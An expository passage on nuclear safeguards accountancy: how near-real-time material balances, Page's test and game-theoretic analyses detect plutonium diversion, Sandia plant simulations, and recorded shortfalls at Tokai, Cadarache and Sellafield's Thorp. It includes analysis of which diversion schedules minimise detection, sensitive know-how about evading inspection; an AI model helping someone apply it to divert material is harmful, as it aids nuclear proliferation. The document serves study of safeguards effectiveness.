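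Until 2025, MAPIT simulated one systematic error for each instrument and kept it for the whole run. Shoman and colleagues then added the option of drawing a new error at each recalibration. This can make a large difference in a long series, because a systematic error correlates only the balances within the same calibration period.

### Tokai and Japan's fuel plants

Most testing of NRTA took place at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant. Research began there in 1978 and became part of TASTEX, a programme that the United States convened to help the IAEA develop safeguards for the plant. In *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system*, Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues (1981) reported that the initial study had found that NRTA could meet the IAEA's quantity and timeliness goals, and that field tests had started.

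The method took another ten years to come into regular use. Ehinger and Johnson date this to 1991 and say the method made evaluation of the monthly MUF more timely. But inspectors found the software hard to use, and its results regularly needed interpretation and follow-up. A major problem was that the operator had no reliable figures for its own measurement errors, so nobody could be confident of the thresholds.

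*Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (Richet, 2014) says NRTA was introduced at the reprocessing plant later, in 2000. Richet, of the IAEA, was describing a programme for four plutonium plants on one site, so the earlier date may refer to a previous system. The programme began in 1999 at a plant making mixed oxide fuel. It expanded to a second, smaller fuel plant in 2007 and to the plant that converts plutonium solution into powder in 2014. By then the reprocessing plant had been idle since 2006, according to World Nuclear News' *Decommissioning plan for Tokai approved*. At Rokkasho, NRTA requires a material balance every month, according to *Evaluation and development plan of NRTA measurement methods*.

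In a fuel plant, the plutonium is mostly powder and pellets, and some of the powder settles in the equipment as holdup. Before a conventional balance, operators clean out the equipment and recover much of this holdup. There is no clean-out when the balance is taken while the plant is running, so each MUF includes whatever has settled since the previous balance. If 0.2 kg settles every week, every weekly MUF will be 0.2 kg too high even if the state has taken nothing.

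In *Features of statistical tests adopted in the Near Real Time Accountancy system*, Nakahara, Kikuchi and colleagues simulated a large mixed oxide fuel plant to see how to deal with this. They expected residuals with the unknown bias removed to be a relatively sensitive indicator of losses. But a correction for steady holdup can also remove a steady diversion. Gupta noted this weakness in one of the workshop's tests. The test looked for changes in the pattern of residuals, so it could not detect a loss that was the same in every period from the start.

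## How much more does near-real-time accountancy detect?

In the illustrative plant, a weekly balance has a 79% chance of detecting 8 kg stolen in a single week, if inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each week. NRTA is much less effective if a state takes the same 8 kg over a year, because the loss in any one week is tiny and the errors on receipts build up over that time.

### Eight kilograms over 50 weeks

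Suppose the state takes 0.16 kg a week for 50 weeks. This is 0.1% of the plutonium passing through the plant, and about one-twentieth of the weekly sigma-MUF of 3.25 kg. A test on a single week's MUF would raise an alarm 5.5% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing were missing.

Adding up all 50 MUFs works better. The errors in the stock measurements between weeks cancel, which leaves only those in the first and last stocks, 2 kg each, and those on receipts. If the 1% error on receipts is wholly random from week to week,

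$$\sigma_{total} = \sqrt{50\times1.6^2+2^2+2^2} = 11.7\text{ kg}$$

and the chance of detecting the missing 8 kg is 17%, with a 5% false-alarm probability for the year. If the error is wholly systematic, the same 1.6 kg recurs every week:

$$\sigma_{total} = \sqrt{(50\times1.6)^2+2^2+2^2} = 80\text{ kg}$$

The chance of detection is then 6%, the same as in Miller's yearly balance for Rokkasho. Real errors lie between these extremes, but even a small systematic part makes the chance almost as low. If half a percentage point of the 1% error is systematic, as in the earlier covariance example, sigma is 41 kg and the chance is 7%. Even if the whole error were systematic but changed independently at each of 12 recalibrations a year, the chance would be only about 10%.

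The next table shows how the chance of detection falls as the state diverts material more slowly. The figures are for a single test on a material balance that covers exactly the weeks of the diversion. Inspectors would normally do worse, since they don't know when a diversion starts or ends.

| 8 kg taken evenly over | Chance of detection, errors on receipts random | Chance of detection, errors on receipts systematic |
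|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 79% | 79% |
| 4 weeks | 59% | 31% |
| 10 weeks | 40% | 12% |
| 25 weeks | 24% | 7% |
| 50 weeks | 17% | 6% |

### Why no test guarantees more than the yearly total

Against a diverter who chooses the schedule that is hardest to detect, no test of 50 MUFs does better than testing their sum. Avenhaus (1982) proves this in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* by treating inspection as a game. The inspector picks a test with a fixed false-alarm probability, and the operator decides how to divide a fixed total loss among the balance periods. Adding up all the MUFs and testing the total gives the inspector the highest detection probability that can be guaranteed for every schedule.

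The proof has two halves. A loss of 8 kg raises the total by 8 kg whether the state takes it in one week or in 50, so the operator can't push the detection probability of this test below 17% by changing the schedule. (This is for random errors. With systematic errors the figure is 6%.)

The other half shows that the operator has a schedule against which no test does better. If inspectors knew the schedule, a standard theorem of statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, would give them the most powerful test. This test adds up the MUFs with weights $\Sigma^{-1}m$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and $m$ is the list of amounts taken in each period. The operator can choose

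$$m^* = M\,\frac{\Sigma e}{e^T\Sigma e}$$

where $M$ is the total loss and $e$ is a column of ones. The weights $\Sigma^{-1}m^*$ are then all equal, so the most powerful test is the plain total.

Under this schedule, the amount the state takes each week is proportional to the covariance between that week's MUF and the year's total. In the illustrative plant with random errors, the state would take 0.39 kg in the first and last weeks and 0.15 kg in each of the other 48. Taking 0.16 kg every week is almost as good for the state. Inspectors who knew it was doing this and used the best possible test for it would catch it 17.1% of the time instead of 16.9%.

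The weekly MUFs sum to the MUF of a conventional yearly balance, so the weekly inventories add nothing to the guaranteed probability of detection. But they can let inspectors raise the alarm earlier, and they improve the chance of catching a state that takes the material quickly.

*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence of Balance Periods* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) gives a small example with two periods and a loss of 19.9 kg. A test on the total detects the loss 95% of the time, however the operator divides it between the periods. A test on each period's residual detects it 99.9% of the time if the operator takes everything in the second period, but only 88% of the time if the operator takes half in each. Which test detects more therefore depends on how the operator divides the loss, which inspectors don't know in advance.

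### Are sequential tests more sensitive?

In a 1990 talk published by the American Physical Society, James Lovett, a supporter of NRTA, said that it improved sensitivity as well as timeliness, "a point that is not yet universally accepted". He said that Page's test on standardised residuals checks whether the slope of the cumulative MUF is changing, and thought the test's biggest problem might be that it was too sensitive.

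Both claims can be true because they concern different schedules. Avenhaus and colleagues simulated a model plant that processes 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year and closes 60 balances, each covering five working days. The operator never recalibrates, so every systematic error stays constant. Sigma-MUF is 4 kg for one balance and 154 kg for all 60 combined. The table shows the chance of detecting a loss of 50 kg, about six SQs, with a 5% false-alarm probability for the whole series. The version of Page's test they used also reacts to apparent gains.

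| When the 50 kg disappears | Page's test on residuals | Single test on the total |
|---|---|---|
| In 40 consecutive balances | 96–99.9% | 9% |
| In two blocks of six balances | 99.9% | 9% |
| In eight balances, one in every five | 94.5–99.9% | 9% |
| Evenly in all 60 balances | 5% | 9% |

If a state spreads its diversion over all 60 balances instead of 40, the chance of detection falls from almost certain to the false-alarm rate. This happens because the systematic error is constant. Balances with no loss show how large the plant's bias is, so the balances with losses stand out. But if the state takes the same amount in every balance period, the loss looks exactly like a bias. Even a steady loss of 500 kg, more than 60 SQs, triggered Page's test only 26% of the time, while the total revealed it 94% of the time.

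The high figures also depend on when the diversion stops. When the loss was spread over the first 40 balances, Page's test gave hardly any warning until the loss ended. The high detection probability came from the 20 clean balances that followed, and there would be none if the state kept diverting. Regular recalibration would also make the contrast between the diversion and the clean period less clear, because a new bias changes the slope of the cumulative MUF too.

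Page's test did much better on concentrated losses. When the loss came in two blocks of six balances, starting with the tenth balance, the alarm came at the 14th on average. A conventional balance could not have detected the loss until the end of the series, and would probably have missed it even then.

Inspectors could run both tests, but they would have to divide the permitted false alarms between them. In the illustrative plant with random errors, a weekly test on the residual that uses the whole 5% annual false-alarm allowance has a 35% chance of detecting an abrupt loss of 8 kg. A yearly test on the total with the same allowance has a 17% chance of detecting a protracted loss. Splitting the allowance equally between the tests lowers these chances to 28% and 10%. For this reason, Avenhaus and colleagues warned against the repeated proposal to use all the available tests at once.

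### Gupta and Bicking's estimates

Lovett also cited estimates by Gupta and Bicking that look much better than the yearly figures above. They calculated that NRTA, with the traditional measurement uncertainty of 1%, could give credible assurance against a loss of 18 kg for a one-week balance, or 24 kg over a year. Miller calculated 246 kg for the conventional approach at the same uncertainty.

If "credible assurance" means 95% detection with 5% false alarms, 24 kg corresponds to a sigma-MUF of 7.3 kg. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, the size Lovett was discussing, that is 0.09% of throughput. A 1% measurement error can shrink to 0.09% over a year only if almost all of it is random and averages out over many batches. The estimate could also be right for a diversion that starts partway through the year, since the balances from before it began would reveal the bias. But if much of the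 1% is systematic, the estimate can't be a guarantee against every diversion schedule.

Lovett also suggested that reducing the uncertainty to 0.3% should make the 8 kg goal achievable, while admitting that scaling the estimates down in proportion was "not strictly correct". The scaled figures would be 5.4 kg for a week and 7.2 kg for a year. The weekly figure is plausible if the stock measurements improve as well. The yearly figure again depends on how much of the remaining error is systematic, since a systematic error of 0.3% on 8,000 kg is 24 kg, three times the amount to be detected.

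### What if early detection matters?

The total is optimal under several assumptions. Inspectors decide only at the end of the year, and they value a detection in December as much as one in January. The operator fixes the schedule in advance and can't change it after seeing the first results. The measurement errors are normally distributed with known covariances, and the operator reports figures honestly except for the missing material.

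The assumption about timing is the hardest to accept for plutonium, which a state could turn into weapon components within weeks. Avenhaus and Zamir therefore dropped it in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (1994). Their game has two balance periods. The inspector can raise the alarm after either period and suffers an extra penalty if material taken in the first is not discovered until later. The operator sees the first MUF and can abandon the diversion if it looks too risky. Avenhaus and Zamir looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

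Without the time penalty and the option to retreat, the inspector's equilibrium strategy is again the test on the total. If one period is measured far more precisely than the other and the two MUFs are strongly negatively correlated, the game has a second equilibrium, in which the operator takes everything in one period. With the penalty, the inspector tests the first period separately and then gives it less weight in the final test. The operator responds by taking less at the start.

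These changes had little effect on the outcome. In one numerical case, a twelvefold increase in the time penalty reduced the share taken in the first period from 50% to 32%. The chance of missing the diversion fell from 61% to 60%, while false alarms rose from 8% to 11%. In the calculated equilibria, the operator never used the option to retreat.

The calculations cover only two periods, so they don't establish what happens over 50 weeks. But nothing in them suggests that valuing early detection would make a slow diversion much easier to catch.

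### Sandia's simulated plants

The calculations so far use simple error models. Sandia has tested NRTA on a more detailed computer model, which follows plutonium through the tanks, columns and evaporators of a reprocessing plant and adds random and systematic errors to each measurement. *Systems Analysis of hiRX for Improved Reprocessing Safeguards* (Cipiti, Flores and Havrilla, 2012) uses this model to simulate the removal of 8 kg of plutonium at five speeds, with 100 runs of each case. The model plant processes 2,000 tonnes of fuel a year, closes a balance every eight hours and uses Page's test to trigger alarms.

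The study compares three sets of instruments. The first represents current practice and measures the plutonium entering the process with a random error of 0.8% and a systematic error of 0.5%. The second uses an experimental X-ray instrument called hiRX to measure the plutonium entering and leaving, and reduces both kinds of error to 0.1%. The third also uses hiRX in two large buffer tanks.

| Time taken to remove 8 kg | Share of the flow removed | Current instruments | hiRX at input and output | hiRX in two buffer tanks as well |
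|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 3% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 150 hours | 2% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 hours | 1% | 39% | 98% | 100% |
| 600 hours | 0.5% | 24% | 65% | 98% |
| 1,200 hours | 0.25% | 21% | 33% | 75% |

With current instruments, the probability of detection falls from 92% to 39% when the diversion takes 12 days instead of four. With only 100 runs per case, the difference between 24% and 21% could easily be chance. The slowest diversion lasts 50 days, so these cases don't cover a loss spread over a year. Cipiti and colleagues expected a plant half the size to have the same probability of detecting the diversion of a given share of the flow, but removing 8 kg at that share would take twice as long.

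Better instruments help far more than frequent balances alone because they reduce the systematic error that builds up. But the 0.1% figure was an assumption. Laboratory tests had suggested that hiRX could reach it, though the developers still had to confirm this experimentally, and a field prototype was under development.

Suzuki and Demuth found the same dependence on time with a different simulation. In their model of a plant that processes 800 tonnes a year, sigma-MUF grew almost in proportion to the length of the balance period, as expected if systematic errors dominated. It reached 13.7 kg for a full operating year of 200 working days. The chance of detecting a missing 8 kg in that balance would be about 14%, compared with 74% in their separate estimate for a 30-day balance.

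### Where cheaper measurements are good enough

Precise measurements are expensive, so Sandia also looked for places where inspectors could do without them. In *Cost Effective Process Monitoring using UV-VIS-NIR Spectroscopy*, Cipiti, McDaniel and colleagues simulated replacing mass spectrometry with an instrument that estimates plutonium concentration from the light a solution absorbs. The instrument takes an analyst five minutes per sample instead of four hours, but its assumed error is 1% instead of 0.2%.

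Replacing mass spectrometry in every sampled vessel inside the process raised sigma-MUF so much that the drop in detection probability was considered unacceptable for the goal of finding 8 kg within 30 days. Replacing it only in vessels with little plutonium, about half of the sampling points, changed neither sigma-MUF nor the detection probability. A 1% error on 100 g of plutonium is 1 g, which is negligible in a balance with an error of several kilograms.

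They estimated that the partial replacement would cut the yearly cost of analysing these samples from about $50,000 to $6,000 and pay for the instrument in four to five years. This would make NRTA cheaper, but it would become more sensitive only if inspectors spent the savings on better measurements of the main plutonium tanks and flows.

### Can process monitoring catch slow losses?

Operators of a reprocessing plant also collect a large amount of data to control the process, such as flow rates, tank levels and densities. Conventional accountancy uses little of this data, but process monitoring uses it to check whether solution is where it should be. Some of the measuring instruments have errors of around 0.1%, and they give readings continuously.

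In *Advanced Reprocessing Plant Monitoring Systems*, Cipiti used such data to balance the solution in each part of the Sandia model every four hours. In one run, the operator removed 8 kg of plutonium over 1,600 hours by drawing off 0.1% of the solution in a tank. The balance for that tank revealed the loss before half of the 8 kg was gone. This loss would have been very hard to find in a plutonium balance for the whole plant.

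That test was favourable, though, because the diversion began only after 300 hours of normal operation and the alarm used a version of Page's test that corrects for bias. A diversion under way from the first hour could be much harder to distinguish from a badly calibrated flowmeter, as in the 60-balance simulation.

A balance of this kind also measures only the amount of solution, not the plutonium in it, so the operator could hide a theft by substituting another liquid unless inspectors monitor the plutonium concentration too. *Generic Quantitative Process Monitoring and Accountability Methodology for Fuel Cycle Facilities* (Cipiti, Severynse and colleagues, 2015) therefore adds light-absorption instruments to the model and calculates a plutonium balance every day. In a preliminary run of the model, the operator replaced plutonium solution with uranium solution over 1,000 hours, and the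 alarm came after about 250 hours.

The less precise instruments make the daily balance less accurate than a conventional one, and Cipiti and colleagues accepted that measurement error would still limit the detection of diversions spread over a very long time. They designed the method mainly for plant operators and national regulators. International inspectors would also have to make sure that the operator had not tampered with the data, much of which comes from the operator's own instruments.

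Similar problems arise at the start of the process, where nobody has yet measured the plutonium in the spent fuel accurately. Cipiti calculated the longest diversion of 8 kg from this part of the plant that the model could still detect. With a 5% error in measuring the fuel, it was about eight hours. With a 1% error it was 320 hours, and with a 0.5% error it was 640 hours. This part of a large plant can hold 150 kg of plutonium, so a 5% error is 7.5 kg, almost a significant quantity.

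Suzuki and Demuth showed how process monitoring could add to accountancy. If a 30-day balance has a 74% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg and process monitoring independently has a 65% chance, the chance that at least one of them detects it is

$$1-(1-0.74)(1-0.65) = 91\%$$

The 65% was assumed for the example. The two methods are also not fully independent if they rely on the same tank-level instruments, since one faulty or falsified reading could then distort both results.

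Simulations alone can't provide a realistic false-alarm rate. Suzuki and Demuth included level records from two tanks at Tokai, which show small ripples and drops in volume when staff take samples. Software must distinguish these from a theft. Suzuki and Demuth considered real data, either from a similar plant or from the same plant before it starts operating, indispensable for setting the alarm. The detection probabilities in their paper and in Sandia's studies come from calculations and simulated diversions, not from trials in which someone removed plutonium from a working plant.

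## What happened when material went unaccounted for at real plants?

Plants in Japan, France and Britain have reported tens of kilograms of plutonium missing. No one has shown that any of it was diverted. Operators usually found it inside the plant or attributed the shortfall to measurement error, though this often took years.

### Plutonium stuck in gloveboxes

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, Japan, started up in 1988 to make mixed oxide fuel. Its workers handled plutonium powder in gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. The operator, PNC, soon noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking to the equipment. PNC and specialists from Los Alamos built a system to measure this holdup without opening the gloveboxes, but the results were uncertain by about 15%.

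By 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium. The obvious explanation was holdup, meaning plutonium left in the process equipment, but the holdup measurement had a standard deviation of 15%, or about 10 kg. Lyman points out that, even if all of the MUF was holdup, the IAEA could not exclude with 95% confidence that at least one significant quantity (8 kg) was gone. If 8 kg had been missing, the measurement would have had only about a 19% chance of revealing it, at a 5% false-alarm probability.

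The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, take out the powder and have a laboratory analyse it. PNC resisted. The dispute continued until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made it public in 1994. PNC then agreed to shut the plant down, recover the holdup and install new gloveboxes, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg.

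The clean-out therefore accounted for about 60 kg, which is good evidence that most of the missing plutonium had been in the gloveboxes all along, but it doesn't show what happened to the rest. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) notes that PNC did not say that the material unaccounted for was below one significant quantity.

Instruments have improved since then. According to Kuperman and colleagues, a newer system at Rokkasho measures fairly pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium with an uncertainty of 6%. If PNC had been able to measure its holdup that well, the chance of noticing a missing 8 kg would have been about 61%.

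By contrast, a fuel plant at Cadarache in France turned out to contain more plutonium than its operator, Areva, had estimated. When the plant closed in 2004, Areva estimated that about 8 kg remained in the gloveboxes. Two weeks into the clean-up, the French Atomic Energy Commission announced that workers had already collected 22 kg and that the total might reach 39 kg. The nuclear safety regulator halted the work in October 2009.

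Areva's estimate was too low by up to 31 kg, or almost four SQs. (Kuperman and colleagues put the error at almost five SQs, but that is the size of the whole 39 kg.) An underestimate like this could have hidden a theft. If a thief had taken 10 kg of the extra plutonium before the clean-up, the operator would have had no reason to think anything was missing.

### Scrap and old stocks

Decades of research and fuel production at Tokai also left scrap containing 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, according to press reports in the mid-1990s. Los Alamos had developed a neutron counter for such scrap, but it worked well only on clean material. Moisture and other impurities contain light elements that give off extra neutrons when radiation from the plutonium hits them, which distorts the count. For heavily contaminated scrap, the measurement error was 10–50%, compared with the 4% that the IAEA expects for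 scrap.

Lyman calculates that an average error of 10% on 150 kg would be 15 kg, so inspectors could reliably detect a loss only if it exceeded six SQs. This assumes that the error is systematic, and measurements of similarly damp scrap would tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the error were random across 100 equal containers, the total would be uncertain by only 1.5 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect the loss of one SQ.

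Laboratory analysis would normally solve this problem, but a small sample from a container of mixed scrap may not represent the rest. The IAEA therefore wanted PNC to purify the scrap chemically and make it uniform. In 1998 the IAEA announced that the operator would do this over five years. Sixteen years later, Kuperman and colleagues could find almost no public information about the results.

Old material also caused trouble at Cadarache while the plant was still running. In 2002 Euratom, which inspects civil nuclear material in the European Union, reported an "unacceptable amount" of unaccounted-for plutonium there. Lyman gives no figure. The explanation was that inspectors and the operator had obtained different measurement results, and that the accounts described some old material poorly. Euratom reported high MUF again in 2003, but by September 2004 it had accepted the explanation of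 the operator, then called Cogema. Lyman wonders why old material would suddenly cause a problem in 2002.

Even a small discrepancy can be slow to resolve. In 2011 IAEA inspectors at a laboratory in Iran checked the amount of natural uranium metal and waste from experiments between 1995 and 2002. Their figures differed from the operator's by 19.8 kg. That much natural uranium contains only about 0.14 kg of uranium-235, or 0.2% of an SQ. The IAEA reduced the discrepancy after Iran provided clarifications, but had not fully resolved it by early 2013.

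### The 206 kg at Tokai's reprocessing plant

A reactor's operator estimates how much plutonium is in the spent fuel it ships, and the reprocessing plant can check that estimate only after dissolving the fuel. The gap between the estimate and the plant's measurement is called the shipper-receiver difference, and it can arise even when both sides are honest and nothing is missing.

In January 2003 Japan announced that this difference had reached 206 kg over the lifetime of the Tokai reprocessing plant, or nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed. A few months later, Japan said only 59 kg of this was unexplained.

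| Japan's revised account | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Discarded with high-level liquid waste | 106 |
| Decayed into americium-241 | 29 |
| Left in cladding hulls | 12 |
| Unexplained | 59 |
| Total | 206 |

All three explanations are plausible. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so fuel loses some of its plutonium in storage. Some plutonium also inevitably ends up in the hulls and the liquid waste. But Lyman doubts that Japan could know the amounts so precisely. Both kinds of waste are hard to measure, and the decay calculation depends on an uncertain estimate of which isotopes the fuel originally contained. If the waste figure had the 25% uncertainty that the IAEA expects for a separate waste store, it could easily be wrong by 26 kg, more than three SQs.

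The remaining 59 kg is about 0.8% of the roughly 7 tonnes of plutonium the plant had processed. This is within the 1% uncertainty the IAEA expects at a reprocessing plant, before counting any error in the reactor operators' estimates. Measurement error could therefore explain all of it, but the figures are also consistent with the loss of several SQs spread over the plant's lifetime.

### The 29.6 kg at Sellafield

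In February 2005 an audit of Sellafield, Britain's main reprocessing site, reported 29.6 kg of plutonium as material unaccounted for (MUF). The operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), said this did not mean any material had left its plants. It described its accounting methods as internationally recognised best practice, and the statistical systems at its Thorp reprocessing plant as the most advanced in the world.

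How alarming the 29.6 kg figure is depends on which plant it came from. Lyman attributes it to Sellafield in general, Kuperman and colleagues to the site's mixed oxide fuel plant. At the IAEA's standard uncertainties, 29.6 kg would be one standard deviation for a reprocessing plant that handled about 3,000 kg of plutonium in the period, or for a fuel plant that handled about 5,900 kg. If the plant handled much less plutonium than that, measurement error would be a poor explanation. Neither paper reports that anyone found a specific cause.

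### The leak at Thorp

A pipe inside Thorp had already been leaking for more than five months when BNFL praised the plant's systems. The liquid that eventually escaped contained at least five times the 29.6 kg of plutonium in the audit.

The pipe fed one of two accountancy tanks, where the operator first measured the dissolved fuel. The tanks hung from weighing devices on the roof of a shielded cell to make this measurement accurate. According to *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006), an account by employees of the operator's group, the failure occurred because jets that stirred the liquid before sampling made the tank sway. The original design included blocks to restrain the tank, but engineers removed them during commissioning because the blocks might transmit too much force to the cell walls in an earthquake.

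Calculations showed that operators could safely stir full tanks for three hours at a time, but the operating instructions did not stress these limits. From 1996 the operators stirred for longer, and sometimes with the tanks only partly full, to see whether this would make the plutonium and uranium measurements for the plant's accounts more accurate. This added to the swaying, which gradually weakened the pipe until it broke just above the tank and leaked.

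About 83 cubic metres of solution collected on the floor of the cell. Lyman puts its contents at 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, while the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the government body that investigated the leak, gave about 22 tonnes of fuel and 160 kg of plutonium. Either amount of plutonium is more than enough for 20 bombs. None of the solution escaped from the cell, which had a steel lining, and the operator had recovered it by June 2005.

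The next table combines the findings of the company's Board of Inquiry, as reported by Nuclear Engineering International, with those of the HSE, as summarised in the same magazine's *Culture clubbed*. The percentages are shipper-receiver differences for three batches of customers' fuel, known as campaigns. The normal margin was ±0.45%.

| Date | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Difference of 0.59% for the first campaign | Staff did not consider it significant |
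| 28 August 2004 | 50 g of uranium per litre in a sample from the cell's sump | The laboratory faxed the result because a computer link was down, and nobody entered it |
| 26 November 2004 | 9 g per litre in a second sump | None recorded |
| 15 January 2005 | Sump level jumps by 8 cm and the cell warms by 3°C | None; the level reading later returned to normal |
| 24 February 2005 | About 60 g per litre in the second sump | None recorded |
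| 17 March 2005 | Difference of 3% for the second campaign | An independent check confirmed it, but staff suspected a calculation error |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final differences of 3.9% for the first campaign and 9% for the third | On 15 April, staff requested a camera inspection |
| 20 April 2005 | Camera inspection reveals the liquid | The plant had shut down the day before |

The sumps should have contained only dilute acid, so any of the three uranium samples could have exposed the leak. The sump level instrument should have exposed it too, but it was faulty. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that the instrument gave over 100 spurious alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, and that operators investigated two of them. Livens and Bodel's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, a case study of the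 accident, reports that the instrument had been in a low-level alarm state for 85% of its operating time since 2000.

According to the Board of Inquiry, everyone it interviewed had believed that such a large loss must be a paperwork error rather than a leak. They considered Thorp a new plant, built to such high standards that it would not leak. But in 1998 the operator had found an eroded pipe there that had been leaking solution unnoticed for years. An internal investigation made 28 recommendations, mostly about monitoring the sumps, but the company kept no formal record of how far it carried them out.

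### Why the accounts were late

The safeguards staff at Thorp deserve some credit, because their figures led to the discovery when the safety systems had failed. But the figures came slowly. The second campaign ran from 9 September 2004 to 29 January 2005, and the first clear discrepancy appeared 47 days after it ended. If a state had removed plutonium at the start of that campaign, more than six months would have passed before the loss appeared in the accounts. Another month passed before anyone looked inside the cell.

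Livens and Bodel point out that the accounts were never meant to monitor the plant and existed to support non-proliferation commitments. That is a reasonable defence of the accounts' role in safety, but not in safeguards. Thorp was under Euratom safeguards, which had the same one-month target as the IAEA.

The loss was also unusually large, which made it easier to detect in the accounts. The leaked solution contained between 7 and 10 kg of plutonium per tonne of uranium, so one SQ corresponds to about a tonne of fuel. In a campaign of more than about 220 tonnes, a one-tonne loss would have been within the normal 0.45% margin. Thorp typically processed three to five tonnes a day, so it could process 220 tonnes in 45 to 75 days.

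Near-real-time accountancy was supposed to prevent such delays. Foulkes explained in *Production and Verification of Materials Measurement Data for Near Real Time Accountancy* that BNFL chose it for Thorp because the plant would have so much plutonium in process, and expected it to give inspectors short-term assurance against diversion. In another BNFL paper, *Near Real Time Materials Accountancy at BNFL*, Jones called it "vastly superior" to conventional accountancy. In 2001, BNFL and Euratom officials told an IAEA symposium that Thorp's system was "fully operational". After the leak, however, BNFL stated in its review that the plant's accountancy system was not designed to track material in anything close to real time. Lyman concludes that the earlier claim was a bluff.

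The leak's location suggests a more charitable explanation. According to Burrows and colleagues, the accounts for the rest of the plant were based on measurements in the accountancy tanks. The solution escaped on its way into one of these tanks, before anyone had measured it. If the near-real-time balances started at the tanks, they could have worked perfectly without showing any loss. But then a diverter could also have taken solution from just before the tanks, and only the slow comparison at the end of the campaign might have revealed it.

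Thorp already collected data that could have covered this gap. Its control system recorded how much liquid left the centrifuge tank and how much arrived in the accountancy tank, and investigators later found a growing difference between the two. Cipiti simulated this kind of comparison for process monitoring, but Thorp's operators did not routinely check it. Burrows and colleagues think the difference would have become noticeable only once the leak was large, close to when it showed up in the accounts anyway.

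Euratom's inspectors had access to the operator's accounts and apparently its process data, on which they ran their own statistical tests. Lyman finds no indication that they noticed the leak before the operator did.

### Years to close a case

The safety case against the company took about 18 months. It pleaded guilty to breaching the conditions of its site licence, and a court fined it £500,000 in October 2006. The company received permission to restart Thorp in January 2007, and the plant closed for good in 2018.

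The dispute about Sellafield's accounts lasted longer. In February 2006 the European Commission, which is responsible for Euratom safeguards, formally warned the operator about accounting and reporting procedures at Thorp and elsewhere on the site. Its *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006 pursuant to Article 83* (2006) did not find that any material had been lost or diverted. The operator went to court that April, which automatically suspended the warning. The two sides then paused the case and agreed on a programme of improvements. The Commission withdrew the warning in August 2009, after its staff checked the results on site, according to its *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010).

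In an earlier dispute over waste stored at Sellafield, the European Commission accused BNFL of breaking the rules on accounting for nuclear material and on inspectors' access to it, the Irish Times reported in *EU warns UK to clean up Sellafield or face fines*. The Commission later decided to take Britain to court. Its energy commissioner complained that Britain had kept none of the commitments it had made since 2000, Mahony reported in *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield*.

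Cost partly explains delays like these. The surest way to find out whether unaccounted-for plutonium is in the equipment or the scrap is to stop production, take everything out and measure it. An operator who is confident that nothing is missing has little reason to pay for that, as the dispute with PNC showed. Inspectors could put more pressure on operators by treating an unexplained discrepancy as a violation of the safeguards agreement. Lyman says the IAEA has been reluctant to do so, and blames that reluctance for anomalies that stayed unresolved for years or decades.

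### The cases nobody knows about

All of these cases are known because a discrepancy was large enough to notice and someone made it public. A successful diversion might produce no discrepancy, or one small enough to pass for measurement error. The lack of any proven diversion is therefore weak evidence of how often inspectors would catch one, since estimating that rate would require knowing how many they had missed.

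A diverter could also use the explanations that operators gave. A state that took 8 kg of plutonium from a plant with a known holdup problem could claim that the material was still in the gloveboxes, and inspectors might be unable to disprove this until someone opened them. Even if a clean-out recovered most of the missing plutonium, the remaining uncertainty could be large enough to hide a bomb's worth.

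Thorp is the only one of these cases in which a large amount of plutonium is known to have left its proper place and the operator later recovered it. That makes it the closest thing to a real test of accountancy, though an easy one in some ways, because the loss was at least 20 SQs and nobody was falsifying records to hide it. But the solution only leaked onto the floor of a sealed cell. A diverter would also have had to get intensely radioactive liquid out of the building, past other safeguards that the leak did not test.

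## Are safeguards adequate if they cannot meet their detection target?

Neither yearly balances nor near-real-time accountancy can guarantee a good chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium from a plant as large as Rokkasho. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the IAEA's planners always recognised that the available measurements were too weak for this, so they added other measures meant to provide assurance of "operations as declared", meaning that the plant is doing what its operator says. Specialists disagree about how far such measures can make up for weak accountancy.

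### What inspectors added at Rokkasho

A state that diverts plutonium from a reprocessing plant has to get it out of the building, and for most of the process the plutonium is dissolved in a lot of liquid. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, estimates that 8 kg of plutonium is contained in about 4,000 litres of solution just after the fuel dissolves, 800 litres after the last extraction cycle, and 30 to 40 litres after the evaporator concentrates it.

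Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras to detect such movements. Radiation detectors at the storage ponds show whether a fuel assembly is coming in or going out. Another 142 neutron detectors track the powder through the gloveboxes where the operator converts plutonium solution into mixed oxide. Detectors and cameras then monitor each filled canister along the corridors to the store.

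Inspectors monitor solution most closely. They have precise pressure gauges in the 12 most important vessels and also receive signals from the operator's gauges in 80 others. Software compares every change in level with the pattern expected for that operation and checks that the volume leaving one vessel arrives in the next. During commissioning, the precise gauges measured volume to within 0.05%, which would be half a litre in a 1,000-litre tank. If someone drew off 35 litres of concentrated solution at once, the drop would be 70 times that error. Spread over a year, the same theft would come to about 0.1 litres a day, too little to see in any one reading.

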